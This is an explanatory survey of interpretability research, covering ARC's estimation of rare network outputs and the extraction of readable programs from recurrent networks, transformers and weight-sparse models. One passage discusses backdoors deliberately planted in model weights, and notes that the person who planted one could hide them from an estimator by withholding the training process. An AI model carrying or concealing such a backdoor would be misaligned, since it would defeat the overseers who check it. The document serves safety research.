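*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the principle that two quantities should be treated as independent unless there is a reason not to. Mathematicians have long argued this way. For example, Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam used a heuristic argument in 1971 to support Fermat's last theorem, more than twenty years before it was proved (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024). Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes such arguments as input and revises its estimate when a new argument identifies a connection between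 quantities. They left open the problem of finding an estimator that accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center gave the project a more concrete target of doing at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* explains why this could matter for safety. Suppose that a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities from about three million runs, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs.

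The organisation's clearest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output without running it on any input. The calculation is easy for a single neuron. If the neuron receives 3x + 4y, where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then the sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5. ReLU sets negative values to 0, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this average by sampling to within about 1% would take roughly 21,000 runs.

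After the first layer, the values no longer follow exact bell curves, and they are correlated because they share inputs. The method therefore passes summary numbers, called cumulants, from layer to layer. These include the averages, the correlations between pairs of values, and higher-order measures of how far the values depart from bell curves. The method drops cumulants above a chosen order, on the presumption that the remaining connections are negligible.

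For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did especially well on rare events. If 5,695 sampled runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,900, by the 3/n rule. With a similar amount of computation, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%.

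Deeper networks are harder, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The organisation has since run a contest to improve the method. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and an entry deadline of 17 October 2026.

Training causes a more basic difficulty. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some of the higher-order connections the method ignores can become important in a trained network. The paper proposes giving the estimator an explanation that identifies which connections to track, and updating that explanation at every training step. Nobody has yet made this work for a fully trained network of realistic size.

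### What an estimate cannot guarantee

The lower bounds for the Max-of-K networks hold even if the explanation is wrong, but an estimate based on a wrong explanation can be too high or too low. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the probability of a catastrophe comes from multiplying the probabilities of its three conditions. If those conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and the multiplication would not reveal the mistake.

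Such a connection could also be deliberate. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model chooses the weights so that a combination of conditions that seems negligible has a large effect. Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for networks like this would need access to the process that chose the weights. A customer who receives only the finished model would not have that access, and whoever planted the backdoor would have a strong reason to withhold it.

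The Alignment Research Center does not require the estimator to check the explanation it is given. It aims for estimates that are accurate on average over the randomness of training, which is weaker than a guarantee for one model. According to *Competing with sampling*, a version with checkable explanations would have to let the estimator run longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, which is 27 billion for the largest Gemma 3 model.

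The explanations would not be readable either. The organisation expects them to be in a formal language, possibly as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An estimator of this kind might still warn developers about a rare failure that no test had found, but they would have to trust its estimate without a proof or an explanation they could follow.

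## Extracting code from a trained network

A trained network can also be translated into source code, which people can read, prove things about and, as Filan proposed, run instead of the network. Two methods do this automatically for small networks. *Opening the AI Black Box* introduced MIPS, which produces Python programs from recurrent networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turn small transformers into programs in a language that mirrors how transformers work.

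Both teams used tasks such as adding, sorting and counting, for which people already know good programs. This makes the results easy to judge, but it also means nobody needs the extracted programs for practical use.

### From a recurrent network to Python

A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a few numbers, called its hidden state, as a memory. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the next item, then computes an output from the new state:

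new state = f(old state, item)

output = g(new state)

Here f and g are small ReLU networks. The whole network already has the form of a loop in ordinary code, so only f and g still need readable formulas.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do the task. Five settings determine the size: how many numbers the state contains, and the width and depth of f and of g. These allow about 75 million combinations, too many to try, so MIPS trains larger and larger networks, with five random seeds for each size, until one makes no mistakes on 65,536 test examples. It then searches between the last two sizes for a smaller network that also works. Of the 62 tasks in the MIT group's benchmark, 16 needed only one number in the state, and the most demanding needed 81.

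MIPS then cleans up the weights. Rescaling a recurrent network's neurons can leave its function unchanged, as in the first section, and so can changing how its state stores its contents. If the state has to hold the last two items, p and q, the network could store p and q themselves, or p + q and p − q, or any other pair of mixtures from which f and g can recover them. MIPS looks for mixtures that make the update simple, ideally so that each number in the state depends only on its own old value and at most one neighbour's. It then rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.

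MIPS next tries to find whole numbers or bits in the state. Suppose the state is a single number that only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS can then store k instead.

Bits stored in a network appear as clusters in its recorded states. When the MIT group trained a network to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. The clusters don't show which pair of bits each one represents, so MIPS tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. The computation grows quickly with more bits, because three bits have 40,320 assignments and four have about 21 trillion.

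At this point f and g are lookup tables. Since the 1990s, researchers have extracted such tables, called finite automata, from recurrent networks by grouping similar states and recording how each input moves the network between groups. But a table can be far too large to read. A memory of five whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10 billion possible states, even if its update rule fits on one line.

MIPS ends by fitting formulas to the tables, a form of symbolic regression. For bits, it generates several correct logical formulas and keeps the shortest. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula and then searches all formulas of up to six symbols. If the search fails, MIPS inserts a placeholder formula, so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

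### The recovered adder

From the network for binary addition, MIPS extracted the program that *Opening the AI Black Box* prints in full. This shorter version does the same thing, with one unneeded variable removed. The lists s and t contain the bits of the two numbers, lowest bit first, `ys` collects the output, and `^` means XOR:

```python
b = 0
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    ys.append(b ^ c ^ d)
    b = (b + c + d) > 1
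```

To add 3 and 1, the program first reads the lowest bits, 1 and 1. Their XOR is 0, so it outputs 0, and it sets `b` to 1 because their sum is greater than 1. The next bits are 1 and 0, which sum to 2 with `b`, so the program again outputs 0 and sets `b` to 1. At the third position both bits are 0 and `b` is 1, so the output is 1. The result is 0, 0, 1 with the lowest bit first, or 4. The variable `b` is the carry, as in addition by hand, but MIPS supplied only the name `b`, and a person had to recognise what it stands for. Engineers call this design a ripple-carry adder.

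The MIT group then proved the program correct. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with an automated prover that checks whether a program does what its specification requires. Here, the specification required the output to equal Dafny's own sum of two 10-bit numbers. The proof covers only numbers of this length, although the group writes that the adder works for "any" binary numbers. The proof also ignores a carry out of the last position, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0. A computer could have tested all of the roughly one million pairs of 10-bit numbers in seconds.

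The form of the proof is more useful than its scope. Its central step is to show that b is the carry from the previous position every time the loop starts. This kind of argument works for numbers of any length, but someone had to understand the program before writing the proof.

The proof covers the Dafny translation, but the network itself has only passed tests. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead of the network.

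### How often MIPS succeeds

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model when the MIT group made the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from examples, with three attempts per task. Both solved 19, MIPS alone solved 13 and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo. The group warned that its benchmark could never show that MIPS was better than any language model, because language models can write many programs outside the range of tasks it studied.

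The MIT group dropped from the benchmark any task that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so the figure of 32 out of 62 measures how often extraction works once training has succeeded. The group counted a network as perfect if it made no errors on at least one batch of 65,536 examples. By the 3/n rule, one error-free batch of that size still leaves open an error rate of about one in 22,000.

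The group found two main reasons for failure, one of which is noise. In the network trained to compute the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers, the states almost formed a regular grid, but a few entries in the lookup table were wrong. A person could guess the formula from such a table, but the automatic search rejects every formula that doesn't match the data exactly.

The other reason is that some networks don't compute with whole numbers or bits. The networks used continuous values to find the most common number in a list, and MIPS can't turn these into code. The group suggests adding floating-point variables, which can hold fractions.

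### Two programs for the same sum

A successful extraction may still be unreadable. One task is to output the sum of the last five numbers in a list. With the clean-up of the weights, MIPS produced this update and output:

```python
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
# after the update:
y = a + b + c + d + e
```

Each variable passes its value to the next, so the five variables always contain the last five numbers. Without the clean-up, MIPS produced this:

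```python
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
# after the update:
y = -d + 483
```

The variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. This program is also correct, but it takes some algebra to see why. Let x₁ be the latest number, x₂ the one before it, and so on, where any position before the start of the list counts as 0.

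| Variable | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| a | x₁ | 198 − x₂ − x₃ |
| b | x₂ | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 11 |
| c | x₃ | x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 3 |
| d | x₄ | 483 − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) |
| e | x₅ | x₂ + x₅ |

The entries for the second program match its starting values when all five numbers are 0, and each update keeps them correct. For example, the new value of a is −b + c + 190, which equals 198 − x₁ − x₂. This matches the entry for a, because x₁ and x₂ become the second- and third-latest numbers when the next one arrives. The other four lines work the same way, which proves that the program is correct for every list of whole numbers.

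Both programs can be verified, but only the first is easy to edit. To make the first program sum the last four numbers instead of five, a reader deletes `+ e` from the last line. For the same change, the last line of the second program has to become `y = b - e + 11`, which a reader could not guess from the program's text. The paper's appendix prints a version of the second program in which b, c, d and e start at −10, −2, 482 and 1. This version gives correct answers despite its odd starting values, because they are what the program would contain if a 1 had arrived five steps before the end of an otherwise empty list, and that 1 drops out before the first output.

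Many of the other extracted programs fall in between. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts every number it reads, and outputs 884 minus the result. The one for the AND of two bits keeps two variables it doesn't need and tests a condition with six alternatives, where `c and d` would do. A language model or an ordinary code optimiser could probably simplify such programs, but it would have to preserve their behaviour.

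### RASP, a language for transformers

A transformer has no loop that carries memory from one step to the next, so it needs a different kind of program. Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP in 2021, a small programming language whose operations match attention and the layers of neurons. Huang and colleagues use their own dialect, D-RASP.

Its variables have a list of numbers for every position in the input. For instance, the variable `token` has one number for each possible token, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 for all the others. Three operations produce new variables:

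- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions. The rule "previous position", for example, gives a high score to the position just before the current one.
- `aggregate` turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of a variable over the current and earlier positions. Together, `select` and `aggregate` do the work of attention.
- An element-wise operation applies a function to each position separately, as a transformer's layers of neurons do.

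A further step, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

One of the test tasks is to find the most frequent character in a string. Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a transformer that had learned to do it:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the string is "o b r o", with a marker before and after it, and the model has to answer at the second marker. The empty brackets in the first line mean no selector is used, so all six positions get the same weight and `a1` contains the share of each token. This is 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 for each of "b", "r" and the two markers. The second line multiplies the shares of ordinary characters by 10,000 and gives the markers a score of 0, so "o" scores 3,333 and "b" and "r" score 1,667 each. The last line turns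 the scores into probabilities, and "o" gets practically all of the probability because its score is so much higher than the others.

Copying a string in which no token occurs twice requires `select`. The extracted program first records, at every position, which token came just before. It then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one and outputs the token there. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, it outputs 6 next, because 23 came just before 6 in the string. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

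An earlier tool, Tracr, uses RASP in the opposite direction, compiling a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that does the same thing. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes a plan to generate random programs and compile them with Tracr. This would provide matching pairs of programs and weights for a decompiler, a tool that turns weights back into programs. Several other projects have tried to recover programs from Tracr's output. But a compiled transformer is built from a readable program, so success there is little evidence that the same methods would work on networks trained by gradient descent.

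### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole transformer as a D-RASP program, without trying to simplify it. The program has a separate variable for every route information can take through the network, and the number of routes grows quickly.

One of the models that learned to find the most frequent character has four layers, each with four attention heads that move information in different ways. The program starts with two variables, for tokens and positions. In the first layer, every head produces a new version of both, bringing the total to ten. The neurons then produce a new version of each of these, bringing it to 20. Every further layer multiplies the number by ten, to 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it receives, so the fourth layer alone needs about 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, of these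 lines. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, and with a fifth layer it would have about 1.6 billion.

Huang and colleagues calculated this length from a formula, without writing out the program. To shorten the program, they give every connection in the network an adjustable gate, which makes the connection pass on a constant when closed. Gradient descent then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the original network's. They prune whole components before individual routes, so they never have to list every route. Finally, they replace the remaining tables of numbers with named rules from a small library, such as "same token" or "previous position", wherever doing so hardly affects the output.

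Three lines remained for this model. The full translation of a one-layer model for the same task was 56 lines long, and pruning reduced it to an equivalent three-line program.

The translation is exact only if layer normalisation can be replaced with multiplication by a fixed number. Layer normalisation, which a transformer applies at several points, rescales the numbers at each position to give them a standard spread, so that (3, −3) and (30, −30) both become (1, −1). How much it rescales one route's contribution therefore depends on what all the others contribute. Huang and colleagues make the replacement, and their method fails if this noticeably changes the network's answers.

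### Which transformers have a readable program

The team trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A model counts as generalising to longer inputs if it gets at least 90% right at lengths from 101 to 150. Decompilation counts as successful if the pruned program matches the model's answers on at least 90% of randomly sampled inputs.

At least one model generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the team decompiled a generalising model for all eight. No model generalised on the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens), and decompilation failed on them. The team also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly matched brackets. Models generalised on 14 of these, and decompilation worked for nine of those 14. It failed for all three languages on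 which no model generalised.

One of the extracted programs recognises correctly matched brackets nested at most four deep. Since `aggregate` produces shares and not counts, the program measures the number of open brackets against the start marker, which occurs exactly once. It allows another opening bracket as long as the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share. After three opening brackets, the comparison is 3/4 < 4/4, so the program allows a fourth. After four, it is 4/5 < 4/5, which is false, so the program does not allow a fifth.

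Decompilation also worked for brackets with a maximum depth of two or 12, but not three. The network trained for depth three depended on layer normalisation in a way that a fixed multiplier could not reproduce. A short program for that depth does exist, since the four in the rule above can be changed to a three, so failing to decompile one trained network does not show that the task has no short program.

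### Why generalisation and readability go together

Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers learn to handle longer inputs on tasks for which a short RASP program exists. This is plausible because a rule such as "choose the token with the largest share" is the same at every length, while patterns specific to short strings need not work on long ones. The new results also suggest that the networks that generalise actually contain such programs. In a plain-language account with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) writes that "generalizable models tend to be more interpretable", even though all the models are similar in size.

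The team's measure of success explains part of this link. To count as faithful, a program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including any messy errors the model makes on long inputs. The team checked this with six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor at the longest lengths. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three. The other three were still too complicated, even on inputs that those models handled almost perfectly.

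The team also trained ten models for each of the eight tasks, with the same design and settings but different random seeds. The last column shows how many different programs they extracted.

| Task | Models that generalised | Models decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
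| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These results still support the link, but it is not a strict rule. The team decompiled two of the ten models for the interleaved strings, although none of the ten generalised, and failed to decompile three models that did generalise at copying strings without repeated pairs. For some tasks the outcome depends on the random seed. Ten counting models differed only in their seed, and just one learned a program that works at all lengths. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers varied in a similar way, but here researchers can read the program in the successful model.

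More training can also make the program harder to read. A model for copying strings without repeated pairs first learned a program that matches the last two tokens separately and adds the scores. Later in training, it switched to one that combines three tokens into a single, much larger variable. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with both programs, so the developers would not have noticed the change from its test results.

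### What 90% agreement leaves out

Most of the extracted programs agree with the network on more than 90% of sampled inputs, and the average agreement after all the steps is 95%. But for two of the programs that Huang and colleagues print, replacing tables of numbers with named rules lowered agreement below their own threshold, from 94% to 86% for one of the counting programs and from 92% to 80% for one that deals with interleaved strings. In some other cases the named rules helped. For brackets nested at most 12 deep, agreement rose from 92% to 99%, probably because an exact rule removes small errors in the learned numbers.

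There is also more to read than the lines of code. The team found a named rule for only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the functions computed by neurons. The rest refer to a table of numbers or to a function with no formula. The sorting program has only five lines, but its first line uses a table with more than 20,000 entries. A person can still follow the method from a picture of the table, which shows that each number attends mainly to the smallest number above it, but they could not predict exactly what happens when two entries are almost equal.

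When every line has a named rule, a proof can be very short. In the program for the most frequent character, each character's score is its count multiplied by the same positive number, so the character with the highest count always gets the highest score, even on strings too long to test. But the one-layer transformer the program was extracted from, which has roughly 800,000 weights, gives a different answer on about 1% of inputs. As with the adder, the proof therefore only helps someone who runs the program instead of the transformer.

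### Matching the language to the network

The two methods succeed on different tasks, partly because recurrent networks and transformers find different things easy.

| Task | MIPS, from recurrent networks | D-RASP, from transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent bit | Extraction failed | Recovered |
| Matched brackets | Extraction failed | Recovered for three of four maximum depths |
| Whether the number of 1s is odd | Recovered | No model generalised |
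| Binary addition | Recovered | No model generalised |

A recurrent network can track whether the number of 1s is odd with a single bit that it flips at every 1, and the program from MIPS does this. A transformer can easily average over the whole input, but that doesn't help much with this task because one extra 1 changes the answer while barely changing the average. The average does directly give the most frequent bit, but MIPS fails on that task because the recurrent network stores a continuous value.

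An extraction method therefore needs a language with operations close to those the network uses. If a method fails, the network may have no short program, or it may have one that the chosen language can't express briefly. Huang and colleagues may have found an example of this. Transformers generalised well on one formal language that C-RASP, a related dialect built around counting, can't express at all, and decompilation failed there. The team suspects its test strings were too easy, so the model may not have learned the full rule.

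In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues limit the method to models that generalise to longer inputs and implement a RASP program. They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short RASP program. The method's main advantage is that it works on ordinary transformers after standard training. Other researchers change the network's design before training, as with the Discrete Transformer, so that there is less to decompile afterwards.

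## Training networks in a form that can be read

Extraction fails when a network has found a solution that the chosen language can't express briefly. Researchers can avoid this by restricting the network before training, so that gradient descent can only choose among readable programs. But the restriction can make the network worse at its task, harder to train or more expensive to run.

### Transformer Programs

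Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer that converts directly into Python. Each part of a Transformer Program reads only a few variables and writes to a named variable of its own, instead of adding its output to a shared residual stream. Attention uses a table that gives, for each value at the current position, the one value to look for elsewhere. It copies from the nearest match, and a separate kind of attention counts the matches. The layers of neurons become lookup tables with two inputs.

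After training, a fixed procedure turns the model into a program with exactly the same outputs, so the program is faithful by construction. But the program may not resemble anything a person would write. Friedman and colleagues trained a model to sort lists of up to six numbers from 0 to 4 and got about 300 lines of code. One attention head follows this rule, slightly shortened here:

```python
if position in {1, 2}:
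    return token == "1"
if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}:
    return token == "4"
```

At the first two places in the answer, the head raises the score for answering 1 if the list contains a 1. At later places it does the same with 4. This is a reasonable guess about where a 1 or a 4 will end up, but it isn't a sorting method. For the list 4, 1, 1, 1, the third number in the answer should be 1, but this head raises the score for 4, so other parts of the program have to outweigh it.

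The best programs got more than 99% of the output tokens right on five of seven test tasks. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the experiments in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* and counted how often the whole answer was right. The table shows some of their best models before any changes to the training data.

| Task | Output tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
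| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Counting how often each number occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking numbers by how often they occur | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Adding two numbers of one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even a program with a perfect test score could be wrong. The counting program had made no errors on its test set, but a logic solver found that it returns six instead of seven for a list of seven 4s. The error is visible in the code, which counts the 4s correctly but has a list of possible answers that stops at six, because no training example had needed a seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new copies. All five were right on each of the 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven numbers drawn from six values, which proves them correct for that range. Before the change, one model had failed on 42 of these inputs, or about one in 8,000.

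Here the solver found the failure, and the readable code showed how to repair it. The ranking program was much harder to repair. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answers 4, 4, 1. The researchers traced the second 4 to a part of the program that correctly counts four 4s. The final step multiplies this count by learned weights and adds the results to the scores for the possible answers:

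| | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other parts of the program | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

Every line involved is easy to read, but the mistake comes from the balance between many learned numbers. The program has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned parts. After retraining with more data and a larger model, it answered 4, 1, 1, again because a correct count had unhelpful weights. Lee and colleagues explained these two errors but did not work out the program's full method for ranking.

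### From soft choices to hard ones

A Transformer Program consists of choices, such as which variable an attention head reads. Gradient descent can't adjust a choice like this directly, because it works by small changes and there is nothing halfway between two variables. During training, the head therefore reads a mixture of all the variables. Each variable has an adjustable score s, and its share of the mixture is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is called the temperature. Lowering the temperature gradually turns the mixture into a single choice. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the shares are:

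| Temperature | First variable | Second variable | Third variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0% |

However, a network can come to depend on the mixture. Suppose part of it must compute x + y. While its choices are soft, it can read half of x plus half of y and double the result, which gives exactly x + y. Once the temperature has fallen, it reads only x and computes 2x instead.

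Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy a soft model can lose when it is turned into a program. Partway through training, one soft model for addition got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted at that point got 14.2%. Lowering the temperature through the end of training gave the model time to adapt, but its final accuracy was only 56.1%. They also trained five copies of a model for a harder counting task. All five exceeded 99.89% accuracy while soft, but only one finished at 100%.

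These losses come from training, because Friedman and colleagues could write perfect Transformer Programs by hand for many of the tasks on which training failed to find one. In the later experiments, better training data and larger models raised the highest share of fully correct addition answers from 2.7% to 76.3%, but the solver still found errors.

### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built on Transformer Programs but aimed for short formulas instead of long lists of cases. In their Discrete Transformer, each variable is an ordinary number with its own slot. Attention points at one position and copies a number from it. Small networks, which normally read two numbers and produce one, do all the arithmetic. Every result goes into a new slot, so variables can't overlap as they would in superposition, and the output is a weighted sum of all the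 slots. Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1.

The researchers then recover the code in three steps. First, they record where each attention head attends on a set of example inputs and test whether it always attends the same number of places back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent stretch. Second, they collect each small network's inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression to find a formula. Finally, they work backwards from the output, replacing each slot with its rule or formula and ignoring slots with negligible weight.

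One task was to compute the XOR of the current bit and the one before it. The core of the extracted program is

```python
v3 = 3.57 * (v1 - 0.41) * (v0 - 0.41) - 0.61
y = -0.56 * v3 + 0.17 * v0 + 0.10 * v2 + 0.07 * v1
```

Here `v0` is the current bit. Both `v1` and `v2` are the previous bit, because two attention heads learned the same thing. The code looks arbitrary, but multiplying it out and calling the two bits a and b gives

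y ≈ 0.01 + 0.99a + 0.99b − 2.00ab

This is a + b − 2ab with small rounding errors, and a + b − 2ab equals XOR when a and b are bits. Software can do this simplification, which removes much of the clutter that made some of the programs from MIPS hard to read.

However, the formula is only reliable on bits. If both inputs are 0.5, it gives about 0.5, while the two XOR networks from earlier sections give 1 and 0, and the trained network might give another value. Symbolic regression was fitted to only four combinations of inputs, and a small ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the network can't match a product everywhere between those points. A Transformer Program is identical to its network, but this method fits formulas to data, so someone has to check for which inputs they match the network.

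Zhang and colleagues compared their results with the published ones for MIPS on 24 shared tasks. MIPS had produced a perfect program for 21 of them, and the Discrete Transformer did so for 20. Both failed at matching brackets, a division task and a simulation of motion in a magnetic field. The Discrete Transformer also reached only 99% accuracy on binary addition. It could handle five other tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, that MIPS can't express.

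These tasks were easier than average for extraction. The team left out tasks whose rules don't fit its arithmetic operators, and MIPS solved 88% of the remaining ones, compared with 52% of its full benchmark. The inputs were short, usually ten numbers. For tasks that need a memory, the model was given its own earlier outputs. This probably explains why it can track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, since it only has to combine its last answer with the new bit. The ordinary transformers that Huang and colleagues trained never learned a solution to this task that worked on longer inputs.

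The design also requires some knowledge of the solution. In one test, a model had to compute the XOR of the last three bits. Small networks with two inputs failed, with a typical error of 0.47, when always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.5. Networks with three inputs succeeded. But on some other tasks, allowing four inputs instead of two made the formulas less accurate, because symbolic regression had more possibilities to search.

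This control can also be an advantage. On the task of finding the larger of the last two numbers, the model normally calculates the answer with ReLU. When the researchers removed the small networks, it learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. Slower cooling helped with the training problem described above. On one task with an oversized model, cooling over 100 passes through the data instead of 25 reduced the average squared error from 0.0037 to 0.0000004.

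### Networks with very few connections

A language model must handle far more than short lists of numbers, and nobody knows which variables it needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore used a looser restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so a reader has only a few connections to follow for each neuron.

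After every training step, their method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during training, and the sparsest models end with about one non-zero weight in 1,000. The method also allows only a quarter of the activations to be non-zero at a time.

The result is a wiring diagram rather than source code. To measure how readable it is, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with all other parts frozen at their average values. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well overall.

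The simplest of the circuits that they explained closes a string in Python. If the code so far is `print('hello`, the string has to end with a single quote, and if it is `print("hello`, with a double one. The complete circuit has nine connections and works like this:

1. One neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
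2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value raises the score for a closing double quote, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

The parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine it uses. With so few connections, a person might be able to find such a circuit by reading the weights, without first choosing a task.

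Another circuit chooses between `]` and `]]` at the end of a list, depending on whether the list is inside another one. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and chooses `]]` if the average is above a threshold. For the same number of open brackets, the average falls as the list gets longer. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among ten tokens would give 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but two among 40 tokens would give 0.05, which is too low. The researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, even when the whole network was running. Long nested lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

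This result meets the definition of readability in the first section, because people used the circuit to predict behaviour on inputs they had not tried. But a researcher needed about a day to explain each circuit, and the team had chosen tasks that looked simple. The circuit for brackets and its supporting parts have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, which would make the circuit hard to find without a task in mind.

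### Whether the circuits are real

A circuit can do a task on its own without being the one the full model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than dense ones. But the same search could also find circuits for nonsense tasks. For example, Drori searched for a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but a circuit of about 30 parts could follow it with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten parts for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

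In a second test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the gender opposite to the second name works equally well. Many of the circuits the search found follow this wrong rule and fail almost completely when both names have the same gender. The full model gets 81% of those sentences right, so it can't be relying on that rule.

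Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Drori also set the unused parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks freezing them may give more faithful but larger circuits. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger because its predictions held for the complete model. Circuits that have only passed the automatic search need a similar test.

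Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each individual weight matters, so they didn't have to choose a task. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python condition describing those places. For one weight, the condition was that the current word is `import` or `from`. They then tested the condition on new text. The test required that restoring the weight only where the condition held recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and that restoring it only elsewhere recover at most 25%.

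| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

These figures come from the study's strictest test, which used ten separate samples of new text. The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same stories. For every 10,000 weights in the dense model, about 9,850 have no reliable description. The sparse model keeps only about 200 of every 10,000 weights, and about 180 of those have no reliable description. Most of the gain for a reader therefore comes from having far fewer weights to explain.

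The descriptions specify when a weight matters, but a reader also needs to know what it contributes. The conditions can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight with a more abstract role would count as unexplained even if its role were clear.

### What readability costs

The usual objection to readable designs is that developers will not use them because they perform worse. The measurements mostly support the claim about performance, although the size of the loss varies greatly.

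| Readable model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Program, hardest synthetic setting | Standard transformer | Accuracy gap of over 50% |
| Transformer Program for addition | Its own soft version at its best | 56.1% of answers correct, down from 90.5% |
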